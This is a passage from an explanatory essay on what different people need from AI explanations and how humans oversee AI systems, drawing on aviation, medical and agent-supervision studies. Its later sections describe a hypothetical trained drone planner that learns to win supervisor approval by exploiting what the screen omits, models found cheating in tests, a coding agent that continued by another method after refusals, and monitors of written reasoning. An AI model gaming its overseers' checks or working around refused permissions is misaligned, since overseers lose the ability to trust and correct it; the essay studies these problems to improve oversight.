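The workshops are more useful for revealing concerns than for measuring them. Nilsson and colleagues wrote the stories to provoke reactions, the participants included designers, researchers and IT professionals, and nobody had to live with the system. Someone whose heating fails every morning might become much more interested in how it works.

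### Driving and medicine

Driving leaves the least time for explanations. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres while the driver reads a two-second message. A driver who has to take over can use a warning that the car is about to stop steering, and perhaps the hazard's position, but an explanation of how the software classified the hazard would come too late to help. Drivers therefore depend heavily on what they learned before the journey, such as the conditions in which the system tends to fail.

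In the prescribing experiment, advice with an explanation changed intensive-care doctors' prescriptions no more than advice alone, even though the case for explaining a system's reasoning should be strongest in medicine. A doctor can't look up the outcome of a recommended dose the way a controller looks up a predicted distance, and may never find out whether another dose would have worked better. That difficulty gives doctors a reason to want explanations, but it doesn't ensure that the available ones are useful.

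The eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, by contrast, found evidence that explanations help people check the image when they can verify the explanation. A mark on an X-ray shows the doctor where to look for the disease, and the doctor can reject the AI's advice if nothing is there. A list of the factors that influenced a recommended dose doesn't let the doctor check the advice in this way, because the doctor can agree that the patient's blood pressure is low and still not know whether the dose is right.

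## Do the needs differ between roles?

A route planner lets a delivery drone come within 0.7 km of a landing aircraft, though the minimum separation is 1 km. The supervisor on shift has seconds to decide whether to turn the drone away. Over the next few months, a trainee watches the recording, an engineer repairs the software, an investigator works out what happened, and a regulator decides whether the airport can keep using the planner. All five need information about the same few minutes of traffic, but for different purposes.

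| Role | Question | What would answer it here |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on shift | Should I intervene now? | The forecast distance, the time left and where the drone could safely turn |
| Trainee | What will it usually do? | The planner's goal, and its behaviour in many situations, including some where it fails |
| Engineer | What must I repair? | The positions the planner used, the paths it examined and the step that went wrong |
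| Investigator or auditor | Why did it happen, and who answers for it? | A record of the planner's inputs and outputs, the supervisor's screen and the supervisor's actions |
| Regulator | May it be used? | How often this happens, in what conditions, and whether a supervisor can realistically prevent it |

Only the engineer is mainly concerned with how the algorithm works. The investigator also needs to know what was on the supervisor's screen, since it would be unfair to blame someone for ignoring a warning that never appeared.

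Trainees have to learn to predict what the planner will do in situations they haven't met yet. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, treats this as a different purpose from understanding why a system made a particular decision. Practice may be a better way to learn this kind of prediction than explanation. Some of the people Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* preferred trying out a system to having someone explain it.

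Different people often answer the investigator's two questions. EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024), the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning, says that an official safety investigation aims to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible. Courts and employers decide responsibility. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that IEEE P7001, a transparency standard, also lists accident investigators separately from lawyers and expert witnesses.

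Regulators can learn a lot without looking inside the software. Weller suggests that if accidents are rare enough, society may accept self-driving cars based on safety tests, much as it accepts aircraft autopilots. But a regulator still needs to know whether the tests resemble real use. EASA (2026) recommends that aviation authorities ask what a system is for, what it should not be used for, how the developers selected its data, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic.

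### Two kinds of explainability

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. It distinguishes two kinds by audience. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its decisions while they work. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need to connect inputs with outputs, find errors and bias, and establish where the model stops being reliable.

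EASA groups the people who work before and after a flight together because they all want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. A maintenance engineer who analyses what an AI system did during a flight belongs in this group, but one who uses AI to help decide which aircraft part to replace is an end user.

The names resemble Zou and Borst's operational and engineering transparency, but those categories divide information by its content, not by who receives it. EASA suggests telling end users the goal behind a decision, the data sources, the trade-offs the system made and the assumptions behind its training. It also suggests telling them the steps of the system's reasoning and the weight given to each factor, which Zou and Borst would mostly count as internal workings.

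EASA's list of suggestions doesn't include the expected outcome of an action, possibly because its definition covers how a system reached a result, not what will happen next. Still, a designer who followed the list literally could leave out the forecast distance, the kind of information that participants in the Delft survey valued most.

The need for operational explainability also depends on how much the AI does. EASA sees no new need when AI only improves existing information, for example by helping pilots spot other traffic. The need starts when the system recommends decisions and ends when no end user remains. Development explainability is necessary at every level, so removing the supervisor would not reduce what engineers, investigators and regulators have to know. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft of its next concept paper, which covers operations where the end user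 is remote or absent.

EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. This may mean recording voices, or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system also needs a memory that survives a crash.

Such a recording need not contain every step of the algorithm. The grid planner from the drone simulator would repeat its search exactly if given the same inputs, so an investigator could rerun it to see the steps. The sampling planner would choose different random points each time, so the recorder would have to save those too. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what an investigator will need.

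### Why controllers want explanations

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries when they would need an explanation from an AI system. Three of the eight were also instructors. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector, rather than using a working system. In the scenario, an AI system detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The controllers then considered 11 goals they might have at that point or afterwards, and said for each whether they would need an explanation. The researchers had adapted the goals from a general framework for explainable AI.

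| Goal | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Understand why similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Learn new strategies from the AI | 6 |
| Settle a disagreement with the AI, improve its advice, or balance several objectives | About half for each |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
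| Act on advice that matches their own view | None, but 1 on request |

The two remaining goals were checking that the advice was safe and detecting bias, such as a tendency to deal with higher aircraft first. Controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations for these goals.

Reporting produced the clearest need, but the controllers ranked it low in importance among the 11 goals. Its median rank was 9.25, compared with 9.5 for communicating with supervisors and 1.5 for safety, which came first. With only eight controllers, the differences in rank were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The researchers described the safety goal as knowing whether the advice would give a safe resolution, and gave the closest point of approach and the safety margin as examples. A forecast of the outcome would provide most of this information.

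Among other things, the controllers wanted help writing their reports. They suggested that AI could replay the traffic, transcribe conversations and cite the relevant regulations. Two also thought it could write the account "in a way that protects me". An investigator would want nearly the opposite. Weller warns that an explanation may benefit someone other than its audience, and here the audience would be the investigator and the person who benefits would be the controller.

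Even an empty explanation can be persuasive. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60 per cent of the time when they gave no reason, 94 per cent when they said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent when they said only that they had to make copies. Winikoff and colleagues therefore want to know how reliable a system's explanations are and why. They have more confidence in explanations taken directly from the decision-making software or its log than in those from a separate model, whose explanations may not match the real reasons.

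Controllers saw little point in an explanation when they already agreed with the AI. Skipping the explanation saves time, but agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right if both could have made the same mistake. A controller and a program that rely on the same faulty altitude reading may agree on a dangerous instruction, and the controller would have no reason to check the data behind it.

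The controllers' views on trust also conflict with EASA's guidance. EASA expects that users with little trust in a system may ask for more detail before accepting its decisions. Five of the eight controllers said they would not need an explanation in that situation, and one pointed out that people who distrust a system will probably be sceptical of its explanations too. A record of good performance may do more to build their trust.

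The need for explanations was clearest in training, where all eight participants called them very important. Instructors pause simulations, point at the radar screen and talk trainees through their decisions, but they don't all explain a scenario in the same way. One controller said it was hard to explain things from a beginner's point of view after mastering them. Another said instructors judge trainees for asking questions they consider foolish. Software that answered trainees' questions privately might help with that, if its answers were accurate.

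### Guessing what other people need

Developers usually decide what users will see, and they can guess wrong. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, asked 13 employees of dairy software companies to predict how farmers would rate four explanations of a cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection. They compared the predictions with ratings from 14 dairy farmers. The explanations were a short text, rules that checked each measurement against a healthy range, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a graph of the cow's recent measurements.

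Six of the 13 developers thought the rules would suit farmers best, and only three chose the graph, which was the farmers' favourite. Farmers gave the graph a median comprehensibility rating of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the developers had predicted 3. One argument for the short text was that farmers have little time, but some farmers complained that it contained too little information.

But the developers overestimated farmers' trust in a system that used the graph. They predicted a median of 4, and the farmers gave it 2.5, the lowest of the four formats. Girmay and Möhrle couldn't explain why farmers trusted their favourite format least. Perhaps farmers liked the graph because they could judge the cow for themselves, without having to trust the program.

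Both groups were small, and nine of the 23 farmers and 12 of the 25 developers didn't finish the questionnaire. The developers were also predicting someone else's needs, so the study doesn't show what they would want for their own work.

In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model played the different roles, and its "ML Developer" persona rated explanations 1.51 points higher for interpretability than its "End User" persona did. But simulated users may only repeat common assumptions about real users, as the dairy software developers seem to have done.

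Experts and novices differ too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that experts in a field rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how a system works overall. AI experts ask for details of how the model performed in training and testing.

The ARTIMATION study of air traffic control gives some support to the first point, because the four people who preferred a fuller display were all students. If expertise made no difference, that would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time.

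Even so, a job title is only a rough guide to how much detail someone needs. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites agricultural research that found this need is related to people's age, experience with technology and confidence in using digital systems.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint the relevant part, Article 14, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the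 system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

For some uses of AI to identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

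Overseers under Article 14 need more than a display of expected outcomes, though the article does not require them to see the algorithm. A drone supervisor could decide to override a route from the forecast alone. But understanding a system's limitations takes the general knowledge a trainee acquires, and detecting a malfunction may take some of the engineer's information. Much of what overseers need beyond the display could come from training.

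Putting a person in the decision process isn't enough either. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish someone whose input is necessary for each decision, such as a supervisor who must approve every new drone route, from someone who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them, such as a supervisor who can stop a drone from turning. They argue that Article 14 requires the supervisor to be in the second position and to be prepared and able to use it. A person who approves every route without thinking meets neither requirement.

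Approvers and overseers need somewhat different information. The approver receives a prompt for every decision and mainly needs to judge the proposal on the screen. The overseer first has to notice that there is something to judge, so alarms and a view of all the traffic matter more.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether oversight works. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and has a stop button, but the checklist wouldn't show whether the overseer would notice an error. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which the overseer monitors the system, and count the errors the overseer catches. That would be better evidence, but it is expensive, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

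### One display for everyone?

People who share a display can coordinate more easily. A supervisor who phones an engineer about a stranded drone can say "look at the red cross north of the runway" if both have the same map. EASA makes a similar point about pilots, who may get weather information from different sources and need to be sure they are both using the same one. A single design is also cheaper to build and test, and people who change jobs don't have to learn a new one.

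The survey found no significant difference between controllers and drone experts, but both groups imagined themselves as supervisors. The result is therefore little support for giving engineers and investigators the same display.

A shared display can also give everyone the same blind spots. An investigator who sees only what the supervisor saw won't discover what the display left out. Baum and Laux describe a related problem in intensive care, where a clinician who oversees an early-warning system may, over time, learn to recognise danger as the system does and so become less able to notice what it misses.

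Separate displays for each job would also cause problems when people change roles. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, found that individuals often serve in several roles and can have different immediate goals as a result. A drone supervisor may only watch forecasts until the planner fails, then have to work out why it failed and write the report. If the supervisor's display leaves out the information engineers get, the supervisor can't get it when the job changes mid-shift.

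Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight among several people, so that one watches individual decisions, another reviews patterns across many decisions, and another checks that the organisation follows the rules. The person on shift may see nothing wrong with a drone that passes 1.05 km from an aircraft, but someone reviewing a month of flights could notice that hundreds passed that close and ask whether the planner leaves enough room for error.

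### Layers of detail

Layered disclosure is a compromise between one display for everyone and a separate display for each role, in which everyone starts with the same simple screen and can open more detail. For drone traffic, the first layer could show the proposed route and the predicted distance from aircraft. The second could add the reason for the route, the constraints and the alternatives, and the third could contain the search, the cost scores and the recorded data. The supervisor would mostly stay in the first layer. The engineer would work in the third but could return to the first to talk to the supervisor.

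After their experiments with the mood program, Springer and Whittaker arrived at a version of this idea, which they call progressive disclosure. Some of Fennedy's controllers asked for something similar. One proposed a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic, and another wanted to click to see what would happen if they accepted the advice. EASA's guidance also says end users should be able to get further details on request.

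*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) proposes that a trained go-between, such as a data analyst, explain the deeper layers to people who can't interpret them. That could work well for an auditor who has a week, but not for a supervisor who has two minutes.

The main drawback is that people may not open the layer they need. In the experiments that let students choose how much detail to see, the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. Springer and Whittaker cite research suggesting that people mainly examine a system's workings carefully when it violates their expectations, and otherwise rely on quick impressions. Layers are therefore more likely to help with faults that look strange than with faults that look normal.

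Suppose five of every 100 routes have a fault visible only in the second layer, and checking this layer takes 20 seconds per route. Checking all 100 routes takes 33 minutes. A supervisor who checks only the 20 most surprising routes needs less than seven minutes, and might find four of the five faults if faulty routes tend to look odd. If faulty routes look like all the others, the same 20 checks will find one fault on average.

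The software could open a layer automatically when it detects a problem. This is easy when the planner finds no route, because the software can detect that failure. It is impossible when a faulty sensor reports a plausible but wrong position and nothing else contradicts it. To catch such faults, somebody has to check some routes that look normal. A reviewer who isn't on shift has more time to do this than the supervisor, but will usually find the fault only after the drone has landed.

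## What changes when an AI system's goals are learned rather than written down?

The planners in the Delft studies avoid crewed aircraft because programmers wrote that rule into them. For many newer AI systems, developers instead give a neural network many examples, or reward it for certain results, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does well. The finished system may behave as if it had a goal, meaning that its actions tend to bring about a certain result even when circumstances change, but that goal isn't written anywhere in its code.

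Suppose a company replaces the drone planner with a trained one. In training, the new planner proposed routes, supervisors accepted or rejected them, and each acceptance counted as a reward. The company wanted safe, fast routes, but a planner could earn the same reward by proposing routes that look safe on the supervisor's screen. The two goals lead to the same route on nearly every flight. They lead to different routes only when the planner has data that the screen leaves out, such as the position of a police helicopter.

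This seems to strengthen the case for engineering transparency. The argument runs as follows:

1. A written planner's goal is in its code, so a display that states the goal describes what the planner optimises.
2. A trained model has no such code, so people have to infer its goal from its training and behaviour.
3. A goal on its display may therefore be only what the developers intended, or what the model writes about itself.
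4. Ordinary behaviour may fit several goals, so finding the right one may take evidence from the model's internals.
5. Supervisors of trained systems therefore need information about internal workings, even if supervisors of written planners don't.

Most of this holds up fairly well, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone other than the person watching the screen can examine the internals.

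### Is the goal in the code?

Programmers can write a goal in code and still describe it badly. For example, "safe" is a poor description of a planner that scores all distances above 1 km equally. But anyone who can read the code can find the mismatch and correct the description.

People can still read some learned goals. Some robots, for example, learn a readable list of weights for factors such as speed and distance, then use an ordinary program to find the action with the best weighted score. Reading the goal is harder when training produces the behaviour directly. The EU's AI Act covers both cases. Its definition of an AI system, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) quote in *Regulating AI Agents*, includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives".

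Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted and make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. The sales record fits two explanations. Claude may have pursued profit incompetently, or its training may have given more weight to pleasing people than to making money. Either way, a display reading "Goal: make a profit" would have reported the instruction correctly but misled anyone who used it to predict the prices. Assigned and pursued goals can also differ when a model cheats, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found models trying to cheat in its tests.

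A trained system may not have a single goal. It could instead have several habits that work together in familiar situations and conflict in unfamiliar ones. If so, supervisors would have another reason to distrust the goal shown on a display, but they could not find a "real" goal by inspecting the system's internals either. They would do better to learn which situations change its behaviour.

### Teaching people what a robot is optimising

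People can sometimes learn a goal by watching what a system does. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car. The car scored each possible path by its closeness to another vehicle, its acceleration, its change of speed, its turning, and its distance from where the car was meant to go. The total was a weighted sum,

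R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅,

where each φ measures one of these features and each θ is its weight. The researchers didn't expect anyone to work out the weights. They wanted people to understand the car's trade-offs well enough to predict its driving in new traffic.

In their model, an observer starts with some idea of which weights are likely and revises it after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

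Suppose a passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive. On an empty road, both kinds of car would drive the same way, so the passenger learns nothing. Then the car speeds up and merges in front of another vehicle. If an aggressive car would do this 90 per cent of the time and a cautious one 10 per cent, the probability that the car is aggressive rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

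A program chose examples from 21,216 traffic situations to make the correct weights as probable as possible. For a perfect reasoner, one example was enough. People miss small differences between paths, so Huang and colleagues also tried versions that assumed less exact reasoning. They recruited 191 people online, showed each person one set of examples, and asked them to pick the car's path from four options in six new situations. The best version assumed that people reject a set of weights only if it predicts a path visibly far from the one they saw. Its examples taught people more than the perfect reasoner's single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly more than randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

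The variety of examples mattered, but their number made almost no difference. People who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging in front, tended to think it always did so, and they predicted the opposite strategy worse than if they had seen no merging at all. The chosen set beat the random one only after the researchers made sure the examples covered every strategy, and even then the result was barely significant (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

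The experiment supports teaching goals through examples of behaviour, without showing the system's internals. But the researchers had set the car's weights themselves, so they knew what to teach. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of an implicit goal. If the drone company picked examples to illustrate safe routing, supervisors would learn what the company intended, even if the planner had learned something else.

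Carefully chosen situations may be more useful for discovering a goal than for teaching one. The company could give the trained planner the position of a helicopter that is missing from the screen, and check whether its route avoids the helicopter. Random tests are much weaker. If the planner chose an unsafe route on 1 per cent of all flights, 300 random test flights would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if it did so only when the screen left out a helicopter, and no test included that case, even a million flights would not expose the fault. Testers have to suspect a rival goal before they can design a test for it, and evidence from the planner's internals may be most valuable for suggesting which goals to suspect.

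### What people look at when they supervise AI agents

Most recent studies of supervision concern AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by editing files or browsing the web. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists many things their supervisors can look at: an agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its plans, its exchanges with other software and the content it produces.

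In practice, people look mainly at the results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with their AI agents and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agents work, and most never set out to read the agents' reasoning. They also treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, an assumption that the argument about learned goals calls into question.

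In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the later questions.

| Practice or wish | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Review the agent's changes by hand | 74% |
| Check its reasoning, logs or record of steps | 67% |
| Check its work with another tool or agent | 39% |
| Sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning | 42% |
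| Want lasting records or audit logs | 58% |
| Want to see more clearly what it accessed | 46% |

The 67 per cent may not contradict the earlier interviews, because the survey item combined reasoning with logs and other records, and respondents may have been describing checks they made after the work was done. They also volunteered for a survey about overseeing agents, so they may be more careful than most.

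Respondents mostly wanted information about actions and access. Salerno and colleagues don't report that any asked about the agent's underlying goal, although 67 per cent said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within their limits, which suggests why its goal could matter. A drone supervisor who closes an area with a geofence has the same problem, because they need some idea of the planner's goal to predict the next route.

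Looking at the process can even make people less critical. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

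The second study compared two ways of summarising finished tasks. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The two designs were used with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People also took longer with the checklist.

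In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full record. People spotted errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77 per cent against 73). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). The checklist repeated the agent's own claims about which requirements it had met, and a row of green ticks reassures people even if one is wrong.

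### Is it enough to check the outcome?

Supervisors can ignore the system's goal and judge each result, as long as they can see the outcome that matters. For example, a drone supervisor who sees that a route passes 0.6 km from an aircraft can reject it, whether the planner is a written program or a neural network.

Supervisors can miss defects when results take more work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants had a written list of requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

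In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check of their own, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to look over its work. One program, for example, ignored refunds it was supposed to subtract from a bill. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero. In 35 tasks, participants ran a test that could reveal the program's defect, but in five of those they misread the result.

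A visible failure made participants more careful, much as failures made the drone supervisors look more closely at the planner. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

These participants knew the goal and could test the outcome, but they mostly failed because they didn't choose the right test. Knowing more about the model's internals probably wouldn't have helped them much. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that let them inspect and change each step as it happened. By checking the agent's actions rather than the model's internals, they found errors that a review at the end would have missed.

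Learned goals add a difficulty that these experiments don't cover. The hypothetical drone planner was rewarded in training when supervisors approved its routes, so a supervisor who checks its routes on the same screen is repeating the test it was trained to pass. The check is much more useful if it relies on information that wasn't used in training, such as a separate radar feed.

### Written reasoning

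Many models produce text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text gives supervisors a third source of information, between a stated goal and the mechanism. It can be more specific than a goal because it deals with the particular case, and anyone can read it, unlike the numbers inside the network. A single paragraph may include a purpose, a forecast, a constraint and some rejected options, so the text doesn't fit any one category in Zou and Borst's scheme.

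A model's written reasoning can influence what it does, unlike a report it writes afterwards, because the model uses its earlier text as it continues. But the reasoning may not include everything that influenced the action. The search log of a hand-coded planner, by contrast, can record every step of the search.

Suppose the trained drone planner writes, "The helicopter is not on the supervisor's screen, so they will accept this route." The supervisor learns that the planner chose the route to win approval, which no forecast on the screen would have revealed. If the planner writes only that the route is short and clear, the supervisor can't tell which goal produced it. Alarming reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that there is a problem than innocent reasoning is that there isn't one.

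Supervisors also have to find the important sentence in an agent's written reasoning. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10 per cent of the time but always sounded confident. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research in which long reasoning made people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly. Watching both the text and the actions is also hard. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed quick actions.

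Software could do some of this reading. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitoring programs that search an agent's record for important choices it didn't report and point the user to the evidence. The user can then check one assumption instead of reading the whole record. But these programs can use only what is in the record, which is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

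### Specialists behind the supervisor

Some evidence about goals may have to come from inside the network. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to particular ideas, and change those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes too. If they found that the drone planner tracks what is on the supervisor's screen, this would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the planner exploits gaps in what the screen shows. The planner might use the same information to explain its routes.

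Even a fairly accurate test could be a poor basis for a decision during a shift. Suppose 2 per cent of trained planners have a dangerous hidden goal, and a test of their internals detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 planners, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. A supervisor with two minutes to respond would have no time for the follow-up tests that a specialist could run over a month, and could only ground the drones or ignore the alarm.

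Specialists already do related work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes how they audit models before release, monitor them during use and investigate incidents afterwards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight*, a report based on 25 expert interviews, that all of this work may become harder. If it does, examining internals would matter more, but giving that job to supervisors wouldn't make the methods more reliable.

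*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task layer, which contains the AI system and the people who use it, from an oversight layer that monitors the task and intervenes. It divides oversight into at least three layers, much as Baum and Laux suggest dividing it among several people. The paper's main example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, but the same division would work for the trained drone planner.

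| Layer of oversight | Brain scans | Trained drone planner |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects the report on one patient | A supervisor rejects one route |
| Systemic | A developer sees that accuracy is falling and retrains the system | A specialist studies months of routes, tests rival goals and examines internals |
| Compliance | A compliance officer orders retraining | An official suspends the planner or restricts where it may be used |

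Gaube and colleagues turned this division into a planning template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise tested whether the template helps people plan oversight, but not whether the resulting oversight catches more errors. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which would then need limits built in beforehand.

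For a single drone planner, dividing the work between the supervisor and the specialists answers most of the argument about learned goals. The supervisor needs the forecast, an independent way to check it, and a short warning based on the specialists' findings, such as "This planner may ignore helicopters that are missing from your map." The specialists can keep the evidence behind the warning, but the supervisor needs to tell them about routes that looked odd, because those may be the first sign of a goal that nobody thought to test for. The specialists also have to repeat their tests after every retraining, which can unintentionally change what the planner pursues.
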